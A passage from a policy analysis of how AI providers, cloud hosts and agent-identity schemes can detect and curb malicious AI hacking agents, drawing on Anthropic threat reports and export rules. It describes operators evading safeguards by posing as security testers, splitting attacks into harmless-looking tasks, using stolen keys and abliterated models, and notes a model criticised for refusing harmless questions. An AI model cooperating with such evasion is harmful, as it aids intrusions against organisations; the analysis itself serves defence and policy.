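In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group had built its own attack software around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, at times carrying out several operations a second. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scanning a system to breaking in.

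The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. The operators had told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software also divided the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless on their own. Anthropic eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained.

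Anthropic spent the next ten days mapping the campaign and banned accounts as it found them. It doesn't say when the campaign began, so outsiders can't tell how quickly it detected the campaign. Detection came too late for some victims, whose data the group had already stolen. The group also apparently passed its access to victims' networks to other teams for longer operations, and banning Claude accounts doesn't remove that access.

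Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The most extensive was GTG-20006, an espionage operation that Anthropic links to the Russian hacking group Midnight Blizzard. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, with a particular focus on military drones. Its agents checked whether security products recognised its malware and, if so, rebuilt it until it went undetected. This largely eliminated the days of work that a new detection rule normally creates for an attacker.

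Anthropic doesn't say how long GTG-20006 lasted either, but the amount of stolen material suggests that the ban came late. The operation took hundreds of gigabytes of data, including mail from at least eight organisations and more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government body. It also compromised hotel Wi-Fi providers to reach particular guests. Microsoft's security researchers had described that method under the name CaptiveCrunch in July 2026, two months before Anthropic's report. Anthropic doesn't say whether one company's discovery helped the other.

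The same report describes several criminals whom Anthropic suspects of being affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. One went from a single stolen password-like token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Another used agents to collect more than 2,100 sets of access tokens, covering over 40 companies, in about 34 hours. During the break-ins, they also stole API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use an AI provider's models at the customer's expense. They used one of these keys for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations.

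Two other operations in the report lasted at least as long. GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates, ran agents day and night to search for unknown software flaws, and one of its workflows produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. GTG-50029, a single French-speaking hacktivist, attacked European political parties, media and think tanks for a month using only stolen keys.

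| Operation | Known duration | Damage before Anthropic stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Unknown before detection; investigation and bans took ten days | About 30 targets, a handful of successful break-ins |
| GTG-20006 | Unknown | Over 20 targets; mail from at least eight organisations; over 300,000 identity records |
| ShinyHunters affiliates | About three weeks on one stolen key | Over a terabyte of data from one company; data on about 200 business customers of another |
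| GTG-10007 | At least a month | About 50 targets; data or access at three or more |
| GTG-50029 | A month on stolen keys | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets, including about 140,000 records that revealed political opinions |

In all five cases, Anthropic found accounts or keys the operator was using and cut off the operator's access to them, but only after the operator had broken into several organisations. An attacker who needs three hours per victim can compromise many victims in three weeks. But these cases probably make monitoring look worse than it usually is, because Anthropic chose them for being notable and would be less likely to write up an account that a classifier stopped on its first day.

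Providers have more time to act when the harm comes well after the model produces its output. A propaganda operation has to find an audience after the model has written the text, whereas in a break-in the agent does the harm while the provider is serving it. Anthropic removed an account that a French advertising agency was using to fill about 70 fake news sites. The agency had already published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but few real people seem to have read them.

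### The 832 banned accounts

Guru and colleagues at Anthropic studied a much larger group of 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They sorted the activity using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. They calculated the score by adding ratings for the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible damage.

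The most common use was developing attack tools, usually malware, which 69% of the accounts did. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used Claude to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network. Those accounts had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise, but they also saw more people with modest skills using Claude during live break-ins.

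The figures describe what these people used Claude for, so they don't show whether Anthropic caught most of them while they were still preparing. Someone who writes malware with Claude may carry out the attack with other tools. The analysis doesn't give the time between an account's first misuse and its ban, or estimate how many hostile accounts went unnoticed. The researchers also picked accounts with enough detail to classify, which probably favours accounts that lasted longer.

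The most useful result for detection is that GTG-1002 got the maximum risk score of 100 while using only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. What set it apart was software that joined the techniques into one long, mostly unattended operation. A classifier that looks for unusually dangerous requests could easily miss such an operation. Anthropic says it is developing ways to detect patterns such as long sequences of autonomous steps in which the model decides where to go next.

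### Borrowed identities and partial views

GTG-1002's cover story worked because real security firms make the same requests. A provider that refuses all such requests loses honest customers and leaves defenders without help. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, many customers complained that it refused harmless questions about cybersecurity and biology, according to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*. Verifying customers is better than guessing their intentions from each request, although a verified customer can still lose control of an account.

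Stolen keys are harder to deal with. The requests appear to come from a customer who has already passed any checks the provider makes, and the real owner pays the bill. The hacktivist deliberately mixed the attack traffic with the owners' ordinary traffic. A provider may notice when a shop's customer-service software suddenly starts sending requests about breaking into networks, but such requests would stand out much less if they came from an AI security company's key. Anthropic stresses that the thieves took the keys from its customers' systems and never got into its own. That matters for assigning blame, but it didn't stop the keys from working.

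An operator can also split an attack across providers, so that none of them sees enough to recognise it. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal, stole keys for several providers from one AI company. In a later campaign, the same operator attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. Anthropic acknowledged in its report on GTG-1002 that it could see only what the group did with Claude. Sharing indicators helps providers recognise split attacks, but one provider has to notice something first.

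Sometimes the account holder is only passing on requests from someone else. Anthropic alleges that the Chinese developers Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. One forwarded request contained surveillance footage of a person who was being tracked, and Anthropic thinks the user was probably connected to the Chinese military. In such a case, Anthropic can read the request without knowing who the customer is, and the customer is unaware that Anthropic can see it.

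Bans are also a small obstacle for someone who can open accounts in bulk. CyberScoop reports that in a separate campaign to copy Claude's abilities, operators whom Anthropic links to Alibaba used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts and sent nearly 3 million requests a day at the campaign's peak. A state could probably run an operation of that size, though a lone criminal couldn't.

OpenAI's monitoring apparently caught knaithe without any outside tip, but the agent ran on DeepSeek's service, out of OpenAI's reach.

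Blocking requests in real time could shorten the delay. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, the models with its strongest safeguards against hacking, and every operation in the table used its other models. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because Fable had been on sale for less than three months when the report's coverage ended, and Mythos was available only to vetted organisations.

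### Abliteration AI

The company that serves an open-weight model may have had nothing to do with developing it. Z.ai, the Chinese developer of GLM-5.3, can put safeguards on its own hosted service, but those safeguards don't apply when somebody else runs the weights, as The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* explains. The new host sees the requests that Z.ai would have seen and decides whether to check them.

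Abliteration AI, which hosts an abliterated GLM-5.3, has decided to check very little. According to its data policy, *Zero Retention*, the company keeps token counts, times, error codes and billing records but doesn't store prompts or answers. It also doesn't require a standard identity check. The company told Fame Systems that such checks are bad at separating legitimate users from abusive ones, and that barriers to access could shut out smaller providers.

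Abliteration.ai's stated purposes are respectable. Its home page, *OpenAI-Compatible Uncensored LLM API*, addresses security testers, content moderators, machine-learning researchers and defence contractors, among others. A co-founder who goes by Devon argues that defenders have to imitate bad actors to "move as fast as possible", according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*. The argument has some merit, because a bank that wants to know whether an attacker could trick its customer-service agent needs a model that will attempt the attack.

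But nothing limits the service to banks. TechCrunch found that the company's AI accepted requests to write code for stealing passwords saved in Chrome and to help cultivate a dangerous pathogen, as Wright reports in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI‘* (2026). In October 2026, the company added a cheaper model based on DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, announcing it the same week that researchers disclosed two serious flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about seven in ten websites.

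A company that keeps no text can still block harmful requests, because software can check a request in memory and then discard it. Abliteration AI already sells a system that does this, called Policy Gateway, which can allow, refuse, rewrite or redact a request, or send it for review. The company's home page shows it refusing to help somebody harass a colleague. But the customer chooses the rules, and a hostile operator won't turn them on. The company itself blocks only sexual content involving children and material on self-harm.

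The missing records matter more after an attack. Anthropic could reconstruct GTG-1002's campaign and warn its victims because it had the conversations. If police asked Abliteration AI about a customer, the company could probably tell them when the account was active and how the customer paid, but not what the customer had asked for. It also couldn't search old prompts for a canary, a recognisable signal planted where an agent would read it, and neither could anyone else.

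### What the rules require

According to Gizmodo, when Abliteration AI launched its service, no federal policy in the United States, where the company is based, required developers to build particular safeguards into their models. The Trump administration had introduced a framework under which the largest developers could voluntarily submit new models for a government safety check, but the framework exempted open-source models. GLM-5.3's licence also allows commercial reuse. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it alarming that American companies could sell access to dangerous capabilities without regulation. Someone who breaks into a computer with the service's help is still committing a crime, but that gives the company little reason to look for such customers.

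Model hubs, the sites where people share weights, can remove a file or ask people to identify themselves before downloading it, but unlike hosts, they don't see what people do with the model afterwards. Hugging Face was hosting over 6,000 abliterated models, meaning models with their refusals removed, in 2026, according to a count by the US research centre NCITE that Puresource News relayed. The count probably includes many variants of the same models, but Hugging Face evidently doesn't remove models just for being abliterated. Removing them would inconvenience casual users more than hostile operators, who could edit the original weights themselves or download a copy from another site.

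A duty on hosts would have more effect, since a host can see the harmful requests. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) recommends extending obligations along the supply chain to inference providers. Such a rule could require hosts to block the clearest abuses and keep records for a limited time, while still letting them offer models that don't refuse requests to customers they have checked. It would be easier to enforce against Abliteration AI than against a host in a country without such a rule, and it wouldn't cover self-hosted agents.

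### Does monitoring only move the problem?

A refusal or a ban may simply send a hostile operator to another model, as in the knaithe and BOSSAI cases. Uren (2026) writes in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, think AI's powerful hacking abilities can no longer be kept from malicious users. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe worries most about criminals privately running teams of agents on open models.

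Defenders of monitoring reply that a weaker model does less damage. How much less depends on the gap between the best hosted models and the best open ones, and that gap is shrinking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, on hacking tasks. It performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on narrow tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) in longer simulated attacks. That puts it 4 to 7 months behind hosted models, whereas open models from January to September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind.

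Anthropic detected the GTG-1002 campaign two months before Opus 4.5 came out, so the group must have used an older Claude model unless it had secret access to a newer one. By June 2026, anyone could download a model that did about as well as Opus 4.5 in long attacks. Banning GTG-1002's accounts may have given some protection, but it did not keep that level of ability from similar groups for even a year.

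The gap can still be large at any given moment. In Z.ai's own tests, which Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-development tasks in six hours, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 completed 247. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 78.0%. An operator who can't get access to Mythos therefore loses substantial capability, at least for a few months.

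Removing a model's refusals by abliteration may weaken it further, but the evidence is mixed. Tracebit's *Context Bombs Against Abliterated AI Models* (2026) describes 82 test attacks on a simulated cloud network. The original Qwen3.8-27B gained administrator rights in 20.5% of its runs, and the abliterated versions did so in only 2.3%. Those percentages fit eight successes in 39 runs and one in 43, so the difference is large but the sample is small. Tracebit also sells defences against such attacks. Wright's *AI's 'Abliteration' Problem Is Bigger Than China* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment with the much more capable GLM-5.3 that points the other way. Abliteration cut the model's scores on three tests of refusal from about 90% to between 2% and 12% without significantly reducing its abilities. Defenders probably can't rely on abliteration to weaken a good model much if the operator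 has edited it competently.

The criminals' own behaviour is better evidence that displacement leaves them worse off. GTG-50020 tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed. The hacktivist built software to find stolen keys and keep using them. Open models were available throughout this period, so these operators evidently thought hosted ones were worth the trouble. Part of the attraction of stolen keys was that someone else paid and that they hid who was responsible, but neither advantage explains why GTG-50020 put so much effort into reaching an unreleased model.

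Monitoring is still useful, even though displacement means it rarely stops a determined operator for good. It forces the operator to steal access or settle for a model with older capabilities, which may give a hospital time to patch its systems. Bans lose value as the models operators can run themselves catch up with monitored ones, and they lose value faster if companies like Abliteration AI run those models for operators.

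A ban can also stop defenders from seeing whom an operator is attacking. While GTG-1002 was using Claude, Anthropic could see which organisations it was attacking and warn them. If the group moved to its own machines, or to a host that keeps no prompts, nobody would have that view. A provider that has just discovered a hostile operator therefore has some reason to watch a little longer before closing the account, but the agent may break into more organisations in the meantime.

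## Can control of computing power and hosting stop a self-hosted agent?

A hostile operator who loses access to a monitored model can download an open one, but still needs a machine to run it on. If the operator rents that machine, its owner can refuse the customer or switch the machine off. Most agents that attack other people's systems also need servers and domain names on the public internet, for example to receive stolen data or display a fake login page, and the companies that supply these can cut the operator off too. How much these controls help depends first on how large a machine the model needs.

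### How much hardware a model needs

A model runs well only if its parameters fit in fast memory. Developers often use 16 bits (2 bytes) for each parameter, but free software can compress this to 4 bits (half a byte) with a modest loss of quality. At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 3 trillion parameters takes up 1.5 terabytes.

Weights are usually held on accelerators, which are chips built for AI calculations with their own fast memory. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes, so 1.5 terabytes of weights would need at least eleven of them. Eleven would leave only 51 gigabytes for working memory, where the model keeps intermediate results for every token it has read. An agent needs a lot of it because each tool result lengthens the conversation. H200s usually come in servers of eight, so in practice the operator would need two servers, or 16 chips.

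The costs in the table assume $2.95 per chip per hour, which EconoTimes reported as the late-November rate for an H100. The H100 has less memory than the H200 and usually costs less to rent, so the figures for the largest model are minimums.

| Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | Practical hardware | Rent per hour | Rent for 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4 GB | An ordinary gaming computer | None needed | None needed |
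| 27 billion | 13.5 GB | One consumer graphics card with 24 GB | None needed | None needed |
| 120 billion | 60 GB | One H100 with 80 GB | $2.95 | About $2,100 |
| 3 trillion | 1,500 GB | 16 H200s | At least $47 | At least $34,000 |

An operator who is happy with a small model therefore doesn't have to rent anything. The 27-billion row matches the size of the Qwen model Tracebit used in its simulated attacks. A hobbyist with several consumer graphics cards can run a 120-billion-parameter model such as gpt-oss, though renting one H100 is easier.

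Very few individuals can buy 16 H200s, which would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, but renting them for a short time is affordable. A four-day campaign, like the one against Taiwan's government, would cost about $4,500, and the $10,000 budget assumed earlier for a lone operator would last nine days. A well-funded criminal group could buy the chips, and a state has its own data centres.

A check on people who rent computing power mainly affects operators who want one of the largest models and can't afford to own the hardware. They are worth stopping because larger models are generally better at long attacks, and the BOSSAI operator might have done more damage if he had not been short of computing resources. But these operators could still keep the model's weights in a server's ordinary memory, which is cheaper than an accelerator's. The agent would then take much longer over each step,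 which is a serious handicap if it has to act before a security team responds, but not if it can work overnight.

### Checking who rents the machines

A know-your-customer rule for cloud computing would require companies that rent out machines to verify who their customers are, as banks must. In an influential 2023 paper, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government make cloud companies keep records, identify customers who use very large amounts of computing power, and report the high-risk ones. They pointed out that a cloud company can suspend a customer at any time, whereas controls on chip sales can do little once the buyer has the chips. But they wanted a threshold high enough to exempt anyone who isn't developing a leading model, and a person running one agent would fall far below it.

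The US Commerce Department proposed a broader duty in January 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would apply to US companies that rent out processing, storage or networks on which customers can run their own software. The proposal covers virtual servers, whole physical machines and free trials. It sets no minimum rental size for the identity check, so a foreign operator who rented a single H100 from a US company would have to pass it.

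Under the proposal, each company would collect every customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and the internet addresses used to manage the account. It would then verify the identity of foreign customers, and of any foreigner who substantially controlled a customer or owned at least a quarter of it. Companies could use any method that gave them a reasonable belief about who the customer was. They would also need a written procedure for handling customers they could not verify, which might include refusing the account or watching it more closely.

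American customers would not have to prove their identity, so an American operator, or a foreign one who could pass for American, would only have to fill in the form. Foreign companies that resell US cloud services would have to make the same checks, but foreign subsidiaries of US cloud companies would not count as US providers. A company that verified a customer's identity would still not know what the customer was running on the rented machine.

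Under a separate duty in the proposal, a company would have to report any foreign customer who trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The bureau left the technical threshold for later, but the 2023 executive order behind this duty had set an interim figure of 10²⁶ operations. Sixteen H100 chips, each doing the 400 trillion useful operations a second assumed earlier, would take almost 500 years to do that many. The duty also applies only to training, so it wouldn't cover an operator who runs an agent on a finished model.

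The proposal does not appear to have advanced. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, but the identity check rests mainly on a 2021 order, so the department could still revive that part of the proposal.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

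The newest US rule is already in force, but it has a different purpose. For years, a Chinese company that could not import advanced American chips could legally use chips housed in another country's data centre over the internet. The bureau decided in 2009 that export controls did not cover computing power provided through the cloud, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

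The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, narrows that exemption. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that supplies significant computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after receiving the chips. Data centres that were already serving them have 90 days to get a licence. Chip exporters and data centres must investigate who directly or indirectly owns and controls their customers.

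Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, at one data centre or across several that work as one. A chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H200 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 989 × 16, or 15,824, and the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H200s. An operator who rents 16 H200s is using about 2% of the threshold amount.

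The bureau wrote the rule to cover running advanced models as well as training them, so the lone operator escapes it only by falling below its threshold. A small Chinese company might still get questions from a data centre that is adding up how much it supplies to such customers. An operator from Taiwan, South Korea or France would get none, because the rule is about rivalry between states and covers only certain countries.

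An earlier rule, on chips sold to China itself, covers individual users in more detail. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) explains that the Chinese or Macau importer must vet its customers and keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely. The vetting is mainly meant to catch organisations on US blacklists and those with links to foreign militaries. An unknown opportunist like knaithe, working from a flat in Zhuhai, would probably not be on any list, and the US government would be relying on a Chinese company to do the vetting.

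| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What triggers it | Would it expose someone running one agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim's proposal | Never adopted in this form | Computing power on the scale of a leading model's training | No |
| 2024 proposal, identity check | Proposed; apparently never made final | Any account with a US provider | It would identify a foreign customer but not the agent |
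| 2024 proposal, AI reports | Proposed; the order behind it has been revoked | A foreign customer training a large model | No |
| January 2026 rule on chips for China and Macau | In force | Export of the chips under the policy | Only if the user is a prohibited party |
| November 2026 rule on remote access | In force | The equivalent of about 760 H200s for companies from listed countries | Almost certainly not |

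Of these measures, only the 2024 identity check would apply to small customers, and it drew most of the objections about cost and privacy.

### Is the check worth its cost?

Companies that commented on an early outline of the 2024 proposal told the Bureau of Industry and Security that compliance would be expensive. The bureau replied that many of them already collected most of the required information. It estimated that a manager would need about two weeks to design a programme and between half a week and two weeks for each update, plus two or three days of a lawyer's time. Verifying new customers would add a continuing cost. A small reseller could adopt its supplier's programme instead of writing one, and a company that already followed good practice against abuse could apply for an exemption.

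The privacy objection is harder to answer. To find out which customers are foreign, a company has to collect personal details from everyone, including people who will never have to prove who they are. Thieves would want those records, and a journalist or dissident may have a good reason to rent a server anonymously. The bureau did drop the idea of collecting national identity numbers, which it considered burdensome and unnecessary, and the 2021 order required limits on who else could see the data. The bureau also asked whether companies should securely delete records about accounts that only Americans use. Deletion would protect those customers but destroy the evidence if one of them turned out to be a hostile operator.

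Some commenters doubted that the check would work, because experienced attackers know how to avoid identity checks. The think tank ITIF shared the proposal's aim but predicted that its methods would be ineffective (*Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS*, 2024). Others warned that foreign customers would move to foreign companies. To address this, Egan and Heim proposed getting other countries to adopt matching schemes, which would take years.

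The doubters are mostly right that identity checks won't keep harmful operators out. A forged document or a borrowed name may be enough to open an account, and even banks, whose checks are much stricter, don't keep out all criminals. The stronger argument for identity checks is that they leave evidence for investigators. The bureau complained that foreign resellers may not record who their customers are, so that even a court order produces nothing useful. An operator who has to invent an identity, find a payment method to match and manage the account from some location also has several chances to make a mistake.

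A check designed for hostile agents could also be much narrower. It could apply to anyone, of any nationality, who rents enough connected accelerators, say more than eight, to hold a very large model. That would cover the operator with 16 H200s but not a student who rents one card. An operator could not easily avoid the check by splitting the model between companies, because the parts of a model must exchange data constantly and would run very slowly over the internet. Many honest businesses rent that much hardware, so most of the people checked would be harmless. The check would also become less useful each year as smaller models became able to do what only very large ones can do now.

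### Using other people's machines

An operator can avoid both the rent and the check by using someone else's machine. Ollama is a free program for running open-weight models on one's own computer. Normally, only that computer can reach the model, but some owners open it to the internet, often without a password. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports that a joint project with the internet-scanning company Censys found 175,108 exposed machines in 130 countries over 293 days.

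Most of these machines are of little use for a long attack. More than a third appeared in the scans only once. But about 23,000 appeared repeatedly and accounted for about three-quarters of all sightings. The most dependable 5,000 or so were reachable 87% of the time on average. At least 201 machines used standard instructions that told the model to ignore its safety rules.

About 48% of the machines advertised that they could call tools. In Ollama, this label means that the model can write a request for a tool, but the program that sent the prompt normally carries it out. SentinelLABS treats tool calling as the most serious risk because such a machine might run code for a stranger, which probably overstates the danger to the machines' owners. But a hostile operator only needs the model to write these requests, because the operator's own agent framework can carry them out.

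The models on exposed machines are limited in quality. The most common ones had between 8 and 14 billion parameters, and nearly three-quarters of the formats the researchers saw were 4-bit. An operator with a decent graphics card could run something better at home. Exposed machines make more sense for someone who needs a lot of simple text for free, and SentinelLABS mentions spam, phishing and disinformation. The study counted machines that were open to abuse, and it doesn't show how many of them criminals have used.

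Criminals can get access to much better models by stealing it. In May 2024, Sysdig, the company that later reported on JADEPUFFER, described thieves who used stolen cloud passwords to reach AI models through their victims' accounts. It also found signs that they were selling the access to others. Sysdig calculated that this "LLMjacking" could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day. That is about 40 times the daily rent for the 16 chips in the table, so a criminal who steals one careless customer's password could use more AI than they could afford to rent.

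In the case Sysdig described, the thieves used stolen accounts to reach hosted models, so a company could still see the requests. A thief could also use a stolen cloud account to rent accelerators and run an abliterated model on them. Any identity check would then lead to the victim, as it would with stolen API keys. Cloud companies usually limit how many accelerators an account can rent until the customer asks for more, and a sudden bill of over $1,000 a day is hard to miss. These limits and bills may do more to stop this kind of theft than a know-your-customer rule would.

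### Hosts that ignore complaints

An agent's public servers are easier to find than the machine that runs its model, because victims' computers have to connect to them. Most hosting companies investigate when a victim or a security company complains. Intel 471's *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026) describes the exceptions, "bulletproof" hosts that rent servers and internet addresses to criminals and respond to complaints slowly or never. Many operate from countries whose authorities don't act against them, and they rotate addresses so that a blocked site quickly reappears at a new one.

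Bulletproof hosts now own little of their equipment. They typically rent cheap virtual servers from ordinary companies and route their customers' traffic through those. Intel 471 traced one long-established service, run by someone known as yalishanda, to 19 hosting companies. Renting this way makes a bulletproof host hard to track down, but it also means that the companies it rents from can cut it off if they realise who their customer is.

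Intel 471 lists services that provide servers, domains and ways of hiding traffic, but none that rent out accelerators. An operator who wants 16 H200s would probably have to go to a more conventional company. Bulletproof hosting therefore weakens control over an agent's public servers more than it weakens control over the largest models.

### Who can shut something down, and how fast

Unlike refusing to rent out a server, taking one offline happens after somebody has noticed the harm. How much it helps depends on who has the authority to do it and how quickly they act.

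A hosting company can act fastest. Its terms of service let it close an account or disconnect a server within minutes of deciding to, although its staff may take days to read the complaint. A domain registrar can suspend a domain name, which breaks every link that uses the name but leaves the server running. A court can order either company to act if that company is in the court's country, and police can seize the machine. If the company is abroad, a legal request may take months to pass between governments. Governments can also impose sanctions that forbid their citizens and companies to do business with a host.

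Even the fastest of these is slow compared with an agent. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliate needed only about three hours per victim, so a takedown the next morning could only have helped later victims.

The yalishanda case shows how slow the other routes can be. Intel 471 had known the man's real name since 2017. US prosecutors obtained a sealed indictment in 2024, and the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned his companies in November 2025. His service failed in late April 2026, apparently because a Moscow court had put him under house arrest in a payment fraud case. The indictment stayed sealed until July 2026.

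Intel 471 then checked 2,240 of his customers' domains. By June, 1,439 were still active, and 1,156 of them still used servers it had linked to him. That is about 80% of the active domains and 52% of the original list. The other 801 were inactive, but criminals abandon domains all the time, so we can't attribute all of those to the arrest. Nobody had seized the equipment, and Intel 471 suspects that an associate may have kept it running, or that it kept running without anyone in charge.

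New services soon emerged to take over his customers. One came from someone who had apparently been reselling yalishanda's service and now offered the same thing at the same price. Intel 471 concludes that pressure on these hosts has shifted demand to other hosts rather than removed it, and that the authorities would achieve more by going after the ordinary hosting companies, domain registrars and payment services that the criminal hosts depend on.

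The disruption did push some criminals to hosts where they run a greater risk. Of the domains that left yalishanda's servers and stayed active, 84 moved to Cloudflare, a large American company, and others went to firms such as Amazon and DigitalOcean. Those companies respond to complaints and court orders. The newer bulletproof hosts may also be less careful than yalishanda was, which would give investigators a better chance of mapping their networks.

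Agents could make takedowns less effective, because replacing a lost server is the sort of routine job they do well. One of the new hosts already takes orders through an automated Telegram account, and another plans to let customers' software register domains directly. An agent with some money could use either without its operator's involvement. None of the documented agents is known to have done this.

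A takedown also leaves the model in place. If the weights are on a rented accelerator, its owner can switch it off, but SentinelLABS points out that no cloud company can disable a home computer or revoke its passwords. SentinelLABS could not classify the networks of 16% to 19% of the exposed machines in its study. To stop a model on a home computer, the police have to find out who owns the computer and locate it.

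## Can agents be identified or traced to their operators?

An operator can give an agent an identity in advance that websites and companies can check, or investigators can trace an agent's actions back to a person. A hostile operator won't register an agent voluntarily, but identity schemes could still hinder the agent if enough services refused or slowed down agents without an identity. Tracing doesn't need the operator's consent, but the most developed method needs an inference provider that keeps records, and a self-hosted agent has no such provider.

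### What an agent ID contains

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each instance of an AI system, where an instance is roughly one user's continuous session with the system. Two people's sessions with the same model would have different IDs, because their instructions can make the model behave very differently. An ID consists of a unique string and attached information, such as safety documentation, past incidents or the company that runs the model. It can also link to the agent that created the instance and to any agents the instance has created.

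Those links matter most in their example of a telephone scam. An operator tells one agent to run the scam, and it creates sub-agents, perhaps at several companies, to make the calls. The telephone service records each sub-agent's ID with the call. When victims complain, police take the IDs to the companies that ran the sub-agents, with a warrant if necessary, and follow the links back to the first agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that police could probably find the user by tracing internet addresses, so the IDs would mainly save time. The operator could also run the agents privately without IDs, unless the telephone service refused to connect agents that lacked them.

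A service that receives an ID must verify that the claimed issuer issued it and that it belongs to the agent presenting it. Existing cryptography can verify both when a company runs the agent and issues the ID. For people who run their own models, Chan and colleagues suggest something like Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates to websites automatically. That would keep honest hobbyists from being locked out, but a hostile operator could get an ID just as easily.

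In November 2025, the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* said it was too early to know whether such schemes would work at scale. Since then, the most practical progress has been on the narrower problem of proving to a website where an automated request came from.

### Signed requests

Automated visitors usually identify themselves to a website with a text label, but anyone can send any label. Google's Gary Illyes says faking the label of Google's web crawler takes 30 seconds (Rijo, 2026, *Faking Googlebot takes 30 seconds, Google's Gary Illyes says*). Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard, replaces the label with a digital signature.

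*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes how agents can sign their requests to websites. The company behind an agent creates two matching keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the public one at a web address. For each request, the agent's software uses the private key to compute a signature that covers the website's name and an expiry time, preferably no more than 24 hours away. It sends the signature along with the address of the public key. The website fetches the public key and uses it to check the signature, which only a holder of the private key could have made. From then on, the website can admit, slow down or block everything signed under that address.

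The text is a working draft from September 2026, but some companies already use the method. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) names OpenAI, Google and Amazon's cloud business among those that sign requests from their platforms. But Google signs only some of its agent's requests, and Meta began signing a few from its Muse agent around 12 October, as Rijo reports in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (2026).

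The signature on an agent's request normally identifies the platform, not the person using it. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* describes "signed agents", which end users direct but whose platform signs the requests. If one user misbehaves, a website that can see only the platform has to block all of its users or none. Cloudflare has since added a Hashed User ID, which lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent, according to Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*.

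Meunier and Major acknowledge that a valid signature doesn't establish who operates an agent or whether it is benign, and that an operator with a bad reputation can abandon one address and set up another. They designed the protocol for honest agents that want websites to recognise them.

The US government's work on agent identity has a similar focus. On 5 February 2026, NIST released a draft concept paper and invited comments until 2 April (NIST, *New Concept Paper on Identity and Authority of Software Agents*, 2026). *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a project to show how companies could identify their own agents, restrict what they may do and link their actions to the people who authorised them. The project would reuse existing login and access standards and eventually produce a practice guide. NIST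 is seeking advice on a possible project, and the paper imposes no duties. It expressly excludes external agents from untrusted sources from the initial work, so hostile operators are outside its scope for now.

### Refusing agents that have no ID

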